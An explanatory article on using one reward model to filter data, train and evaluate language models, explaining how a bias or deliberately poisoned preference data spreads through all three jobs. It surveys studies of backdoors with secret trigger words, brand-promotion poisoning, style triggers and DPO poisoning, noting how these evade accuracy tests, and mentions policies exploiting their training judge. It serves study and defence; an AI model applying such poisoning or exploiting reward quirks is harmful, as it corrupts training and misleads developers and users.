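# Using one reward model as training signal, data filter and evaluation metric

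## Reward models, their three jobs and what it means to poison one

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should predict how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models because most of what they want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, has no answer key, and paying people to read every output would cost too much. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists several uses: reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), filtering training data, and picking the best of several responses to a user's prompt. Developers also use reward models to grade finished language models. When the same reward model filters the data, provides the training signal and grades the finished model, a flaw in it affects the data, the training and the evaluation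 that should reveal the flaw.

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Engineers add a small layer that outputs a single number, then train the model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score responses, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such judges have extended reinforcement learning to creative writing, healthcare and other tasks where no program can check the answer.

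### From preference pairs to a score

The usual way to fit a reward model rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over pairs of a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

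$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when the order is wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A single score, such as 3.1, can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same model.

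*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the early and influential paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, measured how well reward models predict human preferences. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. In a test that split the labellers into groups, the reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the preferences of labellers whose rankings they were trained on, and about 70% of the preferences of other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

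A reward model learns to imitate a noisy target. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove the ambiguity. The comparisons may therefore not distinguish a feature that makes answers good from one that merely accompanies good answers. For example, if the careful answers in a dataset also tend to be the long ones, a reward model that rewards length will fit the labels nearly as well as one that rewards care.

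### Three jobs for one number

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics perform the same task, which is to score how good generated text is. The jobs differ in what developers do with the score. In the table, "policy" is the standard term for the language model being trained.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What the output decides |
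|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Many responses | A training set | Which examples the policy learns to imitate |
| Training signal | One response | One number | How the policy's weights change |
| Evaluator | A finished policy, by way of its responses to test prompts | An average score or a win rate | Which policy the developers keep |

Lambert describes a filtering procedure called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30, score them all, and keep the highest scorer for each prompt (best-of-n selection). They then train the policy to imitate the selected responses through supervised fine-tuning. Developers can instead keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each, selection by prompt keeps one response for every prompt, while the top five overall include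 two responses to one prompt and none to another. Under either rule, the training set contains only text, without the scores or any record of why each response was selected.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a KL penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference model. The cycle repeats with the updated policy, so the reward model keeps scoring text that its earlier scores helped to shape. Training again depends on differences between scores. In the GRPO algorithm, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt and learns from how their scores compare. *PragReST* (Park, Huang et al., 2026) used GRPO to train models to grasp implied meanings, and dropped every prompt on which all the responses in the group already passed, because the policy can't learn from a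 group whose scores don't differ.

Park and colleagues' pipeline also uses one model for more than one job. In the run with a 14-billion-parameter model, the original version of that model acted as a yes-or-no judge and discarded half of 6,000 generated questions. Under a different prompt, it selected the answers for fine-tuning, and then it supplied the correctness part of the reward. Park and colleagues used outside benchmarks for their final results.

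A reward model used as an evaluator produces either an average score over test prompts or a win rate, the share of prompts on which the policy's response scores higher than a rival's. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used eight reward models to rank 184 language models in this way. They warn that a biased reward model could favor worse systems and hold back development.

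Choosing between checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training, is a less conspicuous form of evaluation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the team used reward-model scores on a validation set to choose its final supervised model and the checkpoints of two comparison models. It also used reward-model scores to judge a contest between two authors to write the best opening text for a prompt. For the main published comparison, the team used human preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI and human feedback, describes a mixed procedure. The researchers shortlisted four checkpoints with high rewards on validation prompts, then chose between them by win rate and by reading outputs themselves.

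Choosing a checkpoint counts as evaluation because it ranks policies, but it also shapes the product. Even when people do the final grading, a reward model may already have selected the policy they grade.

### Writing the flaw as a bonus

A simple sum makes it possible to follow one flaw through all of this:

$$\text{score} = q + b\,z + \varepsilon$$

The term q is true quality, which the score should measure. The marker z is 1 if the response has some favoured feature and 0 if it does not, b is the size of the bonus for that feature, and ε is noise. Suppose the feature is mentioning a certain brand, and a plain answer has quality 2.0 while a weaker one that mentions the brand has quality 1.5. If b is 1 and the noise is negligible, the weaker answer scores 2.5 and beats the plain one. If two answers are equally good and only one has the feature, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer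 a probability σ(b) of being preferred, so a bonus of 1 raises its chance from 50% to about 73%. Whether a given b is large depends on how much quality and noise vary among the competing responses.

Several papers use versions of this sum. Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as true reward plus a bias term plus noise. In their experiments, they bias an ordinary judge's score by adding a constant times a 0-or-1 flag, which a second judge sets to 1 when it detects, say, particular words or self-praise. Huang and colleagues let the bias vary smoothly with a measurable characteristic such as length, and Lamparth and colleagues split the score into a weighted sum of several surface features and a remainder. A single on-off feature is cruder than either of these, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

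The sum is hard to measure in practice. Nobody observes q outside constructed experiments. Wang and colleagues use the ordinary judge's score as a stand-in, but that judge presumably has biases of its own. The feature may also carry real information about quality. The correction that Huang and colleagues propose assumes that quality differences average out to zero whatever the lengths of the two responses. Where longer answers really are better, subtracting the effect of length would also subtract some quality. The weight of a feature in the score also depends on the set of responses used to measure it, a point Lamparth and colleagues make precise. An estimate of b from a benchmark may therefore not match the b that applies to the policy's own outputs during training.

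### Who put the bonus there

Sometimes a person poisons a reward model deliberately. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an outsider could make a reward model favour responses that mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone. They added 2,000 preference pairs to a public dataset, 4.6% of its size. A reward model trained on the clean data ranked favourable mentions above the originally preferred responses in 30.5% of comparisons, and one trained on the poisoned data did so in 95.2%. For unfavourable mentions, the rate rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. This poisoning has no trigger, because z is 1 whenever the entity appears in the wanted tone, whatever the prompt.

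A backdoor adds a condition on the prompt. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator whose labels favour harmful responses only when the prompt contains a secret word. With 0.5% of the preference data altered, the reward model's accuracy at scoring safe responses above harmful ones fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. With 4% altered, it fell to roughly 30%. In the notation above, z is 1 only if the prompt contains the trigger and the response is harmful. The bonus term is zero on ordinary prompts, so it does not affect any average over them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had described the same danger, noting that feedback at scale takes many annotators and any of them might be compromised, but they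 considered it unclear how feasible such an attack would be.

Reward models can become biased without an attacker. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found statistically significant sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user, in all of them, though the four newer models did much better than the old one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem containing neither. No drop in evaluation scores had revealed the habit. User complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar led to a check, which included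 the word "goblin" because a safety researcher had come across a few mentions of goblins.

The goblins also show that how a bias arises is a separate question from when it acts. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, so this accidental bias had something very like a trigger. But as goblin mentions grew under those instructions, they also grew by nearly the same proportion without them.

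Filtering, reinforcement learning and evaluation all use the reward model's total score, so a bonus of a given size on a given feature has the same effect whether it came from an attacker or from a quirk in the labels. Experiments with injected biases can therefore teach us something about natural ones. An attacker, however, can choose a feature that serves some purpose and rarely appears in test data, or can hide the feature behind a trigger. An accidental bias usually comes from some regularity in the preference data, so an auditor who thinks to look for that feature has a better chance of finding it.

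Suppose that three separate reward models do the three jobs and only the filter has a bonus for brand mentions. Too many brand mentions enter the training set, but reinforcement learning gives them no extra reward, and the evaluator can still detect any loss of quality in the policy. If a single reward model with the bonus does all three jobs, the responses that the filter favors also earn extra reward in training, and the evaluator counts them as progress. With the same b in all three jobs, the damage might simply add up from one stage to the next, or each stage might give the next one more brand mentions to act on. It is also not obvious whether any number produced inside such a pipeline would still get worse as the policy did.

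## How one reward model comes to hold all three jobs

Developers usually give a reward model its three jobs one at a time, each for a sensible reason. Meta's Llama 2-Chat family of chat models is a good historical case because *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes almost every step of the training.

To train Llama 2-Chat, Meta first collected human preferences. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model, and marked which response was better and by how much. They made about 1.4 million comparisons. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. For example, bomb-making instructions help the person who asked for them but are unsafe. Llama 2-Chat therefore never depended on a single scorer, but Meta did use its in-house reward models to filter data, provide the reward for reinforcement learning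 and rank candidate models.

The team first used reward models to filter data. Up to the fourth version, RLHF-V4, it relied only on rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the best reward model at the time selected the responses to train on. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was sampled this way. The smaller models were trained on its selected responses, so any bias in the selection would have affected them too.

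After RLHF-V4, the team trained the fine-tuned model further with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was the safety score if the prompt carried a risk tag or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The team also applied a KL penalty. By the time PPO began, the model had learned to imitate responses that Meta's reward models scored highly.

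The same scores also helped the team choose which policies to keep. In each round, the team trained several variants and first compared them by their scores under the latest reward models, "to save costs and increase iteration speed". People later evaluated only the major versions.

Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected preferences on the latest model's responses and used them to update the reward models, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on text unlike its training data. These updates can correct a bias that annotators notice and dislike, but not one that comes from the annotators themselves, since each new batch of labels would renew it. Meta also still trained on some responses that older reward models had picked, because it began mixing in top-scoring responses from all previous rounds after RLHF-V3 turned out to be worse than earlier versions at rhyming.

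### What changed when GPT-4 did the judging

Touvron and colleagues recognized this danger and cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To check for it, they had three annotators rate responses on a seven-point scale, and found that the reward models' scores tracked the ratings well. They also monitored a more general reward model, trained on various open-source preference datasets, and saw no divergence from human preferences. This second check was probably less independent than it sounds, because Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on open-source preference data.

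A more informative test compared Llama 2-Chat with OpenAI's ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. Meta's reward models rated Llama 2-Chat ahead on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3. Meta warned that its reward models might be biased toward Llama 2-Chat, so it also had GPT-4 compare the responses, shown in random order. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

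Some of the difference may come from GPT-4 being a less accurate judge, rather than from Meta's reward models favoring Meta's policy. A less accurate judge would find a smaller lead even if neither judge were biased. Suppose people would prefer one model's response in 80% of comparisons. A judge that agrees with them 90% of the time, with random errors, would give that model a win rate of 74%, and one that agrees 70% of the time would give it 62%. GPT-4 did agree with Meta's annotators less often, matching their choices on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, against 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness model, and on 58.1% of the safety pairs, against 64.5% for the safety model.

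The human evaluation somewhat supports the less flattering reading. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, its win rate was about 53%, lower than GPT-4's figure. However, the human raters saw a different set of prompts, with no coding or reasoning questions, and their agreement on this comparison was at the low end of the range the team measured. The three results point in the same direction, but they don't show how much of the original lead came from bias.

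### Two pipelines from 2026

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Their main reward model is an LLM judge. For each question, GPT-4.1 or the smaller GPT-4.1-mini writes initial criteria based on search results. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1-mini marks each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and a weighted combination of the marks supplies most of the reward. GPT-4.1 also compares the policy's recent answers and adds criteria as training proceeds. This resembles how Meta refreshes its reward models, except that the same GPT-4.1-mini applies the criteria throughout.

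The filter for the final model was mostly separate from this reward. The team fine-tuned on about 16,000 examples, largely written by GPT-5, and discarded those with formatting errors or, for short factual questions, wrong answers. It also tried a filter that deliberately mirrored the reward. The fine-tuned model wrote two to four responses per prompt, and the team kept the long-form ones that scored above 0.6 on both the criteria and the precision of their citations. Training on these responses slightly improved the fine-tuned model. But reinforcement learning then gave worse results on two benchmarks than it did without this extra training, so the team left the step out of its final run. A shared bias is only one possible explanation, and the experiment does not establish the cause.

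The training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also graded the finished model on one of the four main benchmarks, ResearchQA. This required no separate decision, because ResearchQA comes with its own grading procedure and Shao and colleagues followed earlier work in using GPT-4.1-mini as its judge. GPT-4.1, which had written criteria for training, graded HealthBench, and Google's Gemini models graded the other two.

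If the policy had mainly learned to exploit quirks of GPT-4.1-mini, one would expect an unusually large gain on ResearchQA. There wasn't one:

| Benchmark | Judge | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Gemini | 72.3 | 88.3 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 38.1 | 52.8 | 14.7 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 68.5 | 75.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepResearchBench | Gemini | 39.0 | 45.4 | 6.4 |

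This is only a rough check, since a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another. But the gains on the two Gemini-graded benchmarks are good evidence that the policy learned more than how to get high scores from its training judge.

In a more worrying comparison from the same project, the team ran reinforcement learning on both its fine-tuned model and the original Qwen3-8B. The run from the original model earned the higher training reward but did much worse on the outside benchmarks. If the team had ranked the two runs by training reward, as Meta ranked its variants, it would have picked the worse model.

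Shao and colleagues suggest that the policy may have exploited preferences that GPT-4.1-mini doesn't share with other judges, or that the training criteria may have missed things the benchmarks test. Among runs that began from the same model, higher reward usually went with better benchmark results. So the training judge seems most likely to mislead developers when they compare policies that began from different models, although one pair of runs is weak evidence for a general rule.

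Tencent's model for robots, which answers questions about images and plans actions, shares its reward more completely. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) lays out a loop with four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to reason, with a reward suited to each type of task.
2. That policy writes four reasoned answers to each of a large set of questions, and the team keeps answers that score above a threshold on the same reward. A language model also checks the reasoning, and the team favors questions on which the surviving answers agree.
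3. The team trains a fresh copy of the model, from an earlier checkpoint, on about a million surviving examples together with ordinary question-and-answer data.
4. Reinforcement learning resumes from this copy with the same family of rewards.

The reward model thus shapes the policy that writes the data. It then selects from that data and trains the model that learned from the selected answers. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint discards the first policy's weights, but the new model still learns from that policy's selected answers.

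Most of this reward, however, is arithmetic. When the task is to point at an object, the score falls steadily with distance from the correct point. An answer 50 units away earns 0.75, and one 200 or more units away earns nothing. A formula like this can't learn a bias toward brand names or flattery. But if a reference answer is wrong, every step would count it as correct. The risk of a learned bias is mostly in the open-ended questions, where fixed rules don't work and an LLM judge marks the answer right or wrong.

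Tencent's team ran its final evaluation on 38 benchmarks and followed each one's official procedure, so the evaluator was largely separate from the training reward. But the team doesn't name the LLM judge used in training or the language model that checked the reasoning, and its account of the evaluation doesn't specify which models, if any, graded open-ended answers. Readers therefore can't rule out that one model did all three jobs for those answers.

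### When no single team decides

A field can also gradually come to share one reward model. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small neural network that rates an image's visual appeal from 1 to 10. It does what a reward model does, except that it ignores the prompt and was trained on numerical ratings instead of preference pairs.

The non-profit LAION used the predictor to filter 5.86 billion captioned images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the filtered dataset. Other researchers have used the predictor to grade generated images.

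Researchers have also used it as a reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the predictor's score as the reward for an image generator, and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) includes it among several reward functions. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 to raise the predictor's score, then compares methods by that same score. The paper's best method reached 8.17, against 6.13 for PPO.

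This was reasonable for that paper's purpose, which was to find the method that raises a given reward most efficiently. The result doesn't show whether people would find the images more attractive. *PAST* (2026) likewise uses an aesthetic score and PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images, as both rewards and evaluation metrics, but its evaluation also includes several measures that were not rewards.

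Across these papers, the LAION predictor has served as training signal, data filter and evaluation metric for the Stable Diffusion family. One paper describes its training data as 176,000 ratings and another as more than 400,000, so the papers may not all have used the same version.

Taylor and colleagues found a bias toward realism in this widely used predictor. They ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. None of the 177 came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second dataset, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic city scenes, scored at least 6.5, compared with 1 of 762 by Picasso. The researchers concluded that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name for what the predictor measures. In the notation of the previous section, realism is the marker z, with a positive bonus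 b.

The preference for realism didn't require any tampering. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from an online photography competition. LAION's founder, who built the predictor alone, chose its design by looking at the results and weighted the datasets according to his own taste. He also encouraged others to improve on it. The audit covers the predictor and the images it selects, so it doesn't show how strongly the preference for realism carried over into the pictures Stable Diffusion makes.

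### The case for sharing

These pipelines combine the jobs in different ways:

| Pipeline | Filter | Training signal | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | In-house reward models | In-house reward models | In-house reward models for choosing variants; GPT-4 and people for later comparisons |
| DR Tulu, final run | Format checks and known answers | Mainly GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini on one of four main benchmarks; other models on the rest |
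| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | The training reward, plus two other checks | Mostly fixed rules, with an LLM judge where rules fail | 38 benchmarks; possible judge models not named |
| Stable Diffusion family | LAION predictor | LAION predictor, in some fine-tuning research | LAION predictor, in some papers |

Cost and speed are the most obvious reasons for sharing a reward model. Meta's human evaluation of helpfulness needed three raters for each of about 4,000 prompts, and repeating it for every variant in five rounds would have been slow and expensive. Automated evaluation can also get expensive. Shao and colleagues reused published scores for many competing systems because rerunning those systems would have cost a few hundred dollars per task.

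Good reward models are also scarce. When Meta tested two publicly available ones on its own helpfulness comparisons, they agreed with the annotators 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, barely above chance. Meta's own reward model had an advantage on this test because it had trained on the same kind of data. But that data recorded the preferences Meta was trying to satisfy, so a separate evaluator would have been less accurate. A separate evaluator might still have been worthwhile for comparing finished models, because averaging over many prompts tends to cancel random errors but not a bias that the evaluator shares with the training signal.

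A single standard also keeps the stages from working against each other. If the filter favors long answers and the reinforcement learning reward favors short ones, the second stage partly undoes the first. Touvron and colleagues expected that, other things being equal, any improvement in the reward model would directly improve the chat model.

Researchers also want evaluation to be consistent with training. Shao and colleagues list closer alignment between training rewards and benchmark results as a goal for future work. That goal makes sense if the two differ because the training criteria leave out things that users need. Using the same judge and criteria for both would also narrow the gap, but it could have made the run without fine-tuning look like the better of the two runs.

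## Why a poisoned reward model passes its own accuracy test

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, as Meta did when it compared its own reward models with public ones. They have the model score both responses in preference pairs it has not trained on, then count how often the preferred response gets the higher score. The result on untampered pairs is the model's clean accuracy. This test works well for a reward model that makes mistakes on all kinds of prompts, but badly for one whose only serious fault is a strong preference for something uncommon.

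### Five pairs in a thousand

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs and the reward model adds a fixed bonus to responses with some feature. The bonus can change a comparison only when just one of the two responses has the feature, since otherwise it is added to both scores or neither. If five pairs (0.5%) are like this, the bonus can change accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

The actual change would probably be smaller, because an unbiased reward model with 72% accuracy would already get one or two of the five pairs wrong. If the feature always appeared in the worse response and the bonus decided every comparison, accuracy would fall by about 0.36 points. If the feature appeared equally often in better and worse responses, accuracy would fall by about 0.1 points.

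Chance alone has a larger effect. The standard error, which measures how much accuracy typically varies from one random sample of pairs to another, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points, nearly three times the largest effect the bias could have. Developers would need about 32,000 pairs before a shift of 0.5 points amounted to two standard errors. Testing a clean and a poisoned reward model on the same pairs would remove some of this noise, but developers who don't suspect poisoning have no clean twin to compare with.

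Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the bonus. Once b is large enough to decide all five comparisons, making it ten times larger doesn't change the test result, but it would give a policy in training a much stronger incentive to produce the feature.

A share of 0.5% is realistic. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, only one response used bold text in about 1.4% of the chat pairs, 0.5% of the safety pairs and 0.05% of the reasoning pairs. Lists were more common, and about 12% of safety pairs had a list in only one response, so a strong bias toward lists could visibly change accuracy there.

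### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create such a bias. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, removed the examples containing the format under study, and added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred response had bold text or a list. They then tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of responses per format. The two responses in each pair were identical except for formatting, so an unbiased model should prefer the formatted one about half the time.

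| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to roughly 500 pairs. For lists, about 100 pairs did most of the work.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, trained on data that still contained all its formatting, with one trained to ignore formatting. The ordinary model scored the bold response higher in 89% of matched pairs and the response with a list higher in 92.5%, compared with 50.5% and 53% for the corrected model. Yet their RewardBench accuracies differed by no more than 1.4 points in three of the four categories. In the fourth, reasoning, the corrected model scored 89.7% and the ordinary one 85.1%. A developer might have picked the better model because of that gap, but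 could not have learned from it that the other model had a bias toward lists. The comparison somewhat favours the argument here, because the researchers had first removed the test pairs in which only one response had the format.

Reward models can develop these preferences without deliberate poisoning. ArmoRM, a public reward model that rates several aspects of quality separately, scored the bold version higher in 98% of the matched pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that a high benchmark rank did not predict how far a reward model favoured gender or occupational stereotypes. Leading models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but favoured gender and occupational ones, and the two tendencies partly cancelled out in the overall score.

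### When the test set shares the bias

The test labels can also be biased. Developers often set aside part of their preference data for testing, so whatever biased the training labels also biases the test labels. If an attacker altered 0.5% of the pairs before the split, about 0.5% of the test pairs carry the attacker's labels, and matching them raises a poisoned reward model's measured accuracy.

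Public benchmarks can have a similar problem. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding superficial cues that predict labels, found several in RewardBench 2. Apologetic refusals very strongly predicted the preferred response in the safety category, and length and formatting helped predict it in others. An apologetic refusal may well be the right answer to a dangerous request, but a reward model that had learned only to score apologies highly would get many of the same pairs right.

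Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built an extreme case by training a language model to write good answers containing the word "AI" and poor answers without it, mostly on prompts containing a common phrase. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. The word itself did not raise an answer's ranking with GPT-4.1, and human raters produced a similar imbalance.

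The reward model trained on these pairs learned to favor the word anyway. On new pairs with otherwise similar content, it gave the higher score to the version with "AI" 76.9% of the time. On a held-out portion of the original data, however, that preference would nearly always agree with the label, so it would count as correct on an accuracy test. Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between quality and the keyword, and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

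Matched pairs exposed this bias, and newer benchmarks, such as those used by *BiasReducer* (2026), test directly for superficial preferences. These tests can only detect preferences for features that someone thought to include.

### A trigger the test never contains

A trigger is the extreme case of this problem, because the bias affects no test pairs if no test prompt contains the secret word.

Rando and Tramèr showed this using Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Anthropic's public data on which of two replies is less harmful. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 pairs, once as written and once with the trigger added to every prompt. The fall from 75% to 44% described earlier is the average across the two model sizes. The table gives the share of pairs in which the harmless reply scored higher.

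| Data poisoned | 7B, clean | 7B, with trigger | 13B, clean | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning barely changes accuracy on the clean test. With 2,200 pairs, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and most of the differences between clean and poisoned models are no larger than chance would produce. Every poisoned 7B model scored slightly higher on the clean test than the unpoisoned one, and the best 13B model had 5% poisoned data. A developer who chose by clean accuracy would have picked a poisoned reward model at either size.

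With the trigger present, the most heavily poisoned models nearly reversed their rankings. A complete reversal would take a model from 74% accuracy to 26%, and the 7B model with 10% poisoning fell to 27.2%. With 0.5% poisoning, or only 212 conversations, the reversal was partial, but the harmful reply was still more likely to score higher. Neither model size nor the choice of trigger word made a clear difference.

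Attacks with other aims were similarly hard to detect. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their brand-promotion attack left clean accuracy essentially unchanged. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attack designed to make answers longer only slightly reduced the reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons.

### The policy is harder to poison

A policy trained with a poisoned reward model does not always learn the backdoor. When Rando and Tramèr used their 7B reward models to train policies with PPO, the backdoor appeared reliably in the policy only once they had poisoned about 5% of the preference data (some 2,100 conversations). At lower rates, the reward model could score harmful replies much higher than harmless ones when the trigger was present, while the policy still refused.

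There were two exceptions at 3%. Running PPO for two passes over the data instead of one produced a weaker backdoor. Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked, but the effect carried over only partly to other harmful topics.

Part of the explanation is probably how often the trigger appears in the policy's training prompts. Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts for reward modelling and PPO, so with 0.5% poisoning only about one training prompt in 200 contained the secret word, which gave the policy few chances to earn the reward for a harmful reply. Higher poisoning rates gave it more chances and also made the reward model more confident in its reversed preference. The researchers also suggest that this kind of training may tolerate bad labels because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators.

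The 5% figure therefore applies to poison that depends on a trigger. A bias toward brand mentions or bold text needs no trigger and can raise the reward on any prompt, so the policy has far more opportunities to learn it. Rando and Tramèr's setup also helped the attacker, because nobody checked the labels and the triggered prompts went straight into PPO. If PPO had used fresh prompts, the policy might never have been trained on the trigger.

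To measure harm, the researchers generated replies to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then removed the trigger from the prompts and scored the replies with a separate reward model trained on clean data. If they had left the trigger in and used the poisoned reward model, harmful replies would have received higher scores and the successful attack would have looked like an improvement. Even with the clean reward model, they could detect the backdoor only because they knew which word to add, since the average reward on ordinary prompts held steady as poisoning increased.

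### What newer attacks have changed

Since 2023, researchers have relaxed several of these conditions. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the secret word with angry language accompanying a violent request. With 1% of the data poisoned, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained by PPO gave harmful replies to 65.5% of violent requests with angry phrases it had not seen in training. A model poisoned with a fixed word gave harmful replies to 43.7% of the same requests, so perhaps 22 points of the effect come from the broader trigger.

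The fixed word also worked at 1%, producing harmful replies about 62% of the time. This 1% is hard to compare with Rando and Tramèr's 5% because Dutta and colleagues used smaller models, poisoned only violent prompts, and had GPT-4.1 count harmful replies instead of comparing average rewards. Their models also gave harmful replies to more than a fifth of normal inputs. The results suggest that 5% is unsafe as a general threshold, but they don't establish a new one.

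A style can also turn up in ordinary conversation, which a nonsense word almost never does, so some test pairs might contain the trigger by accident. If they are as rare as the five pairs in a thousand, the bias will still not show in overall accuracy.

Checking labels may not help either. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned reward models for image generators with pairs designed so that an honest annotator would choose the image the attacker wanted. The chosen images looked normal to people, but the reward model processed them as if they contained a target concept. With 2% poisoning, two reward models preferred images with the target concept in 88% to 100% of comparisons across six trigger-and-concept combinations. One trigger was the word "fruit", which made the reward models favour strawberries. The attack assumes the attacker knows which image encoder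 the reward model uses.

Attacks can also work without a separate reward model, because direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. Dutta and colleagues found DPO somewhat easier to poison than PPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained by DPO with 10% poisoned pairs came to favour the attacker's response on nearly all of those pairs, and the attack's success rate on new prompts rose for both. The training also raised one model's helpfulness score by 18.3 points, so anyone looking only at that score would have been reassured.

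It is still unclear whether the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount. Rando and Tramèr thought the share did, since two training passes over data that was 3% poisoned had less effect than one pass over data that was 5% poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that the amount matters more in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In its experiments, 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. If reward models behave like that, collecting more honest preference data would offer little protection.

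### Accuracy and the policy that results

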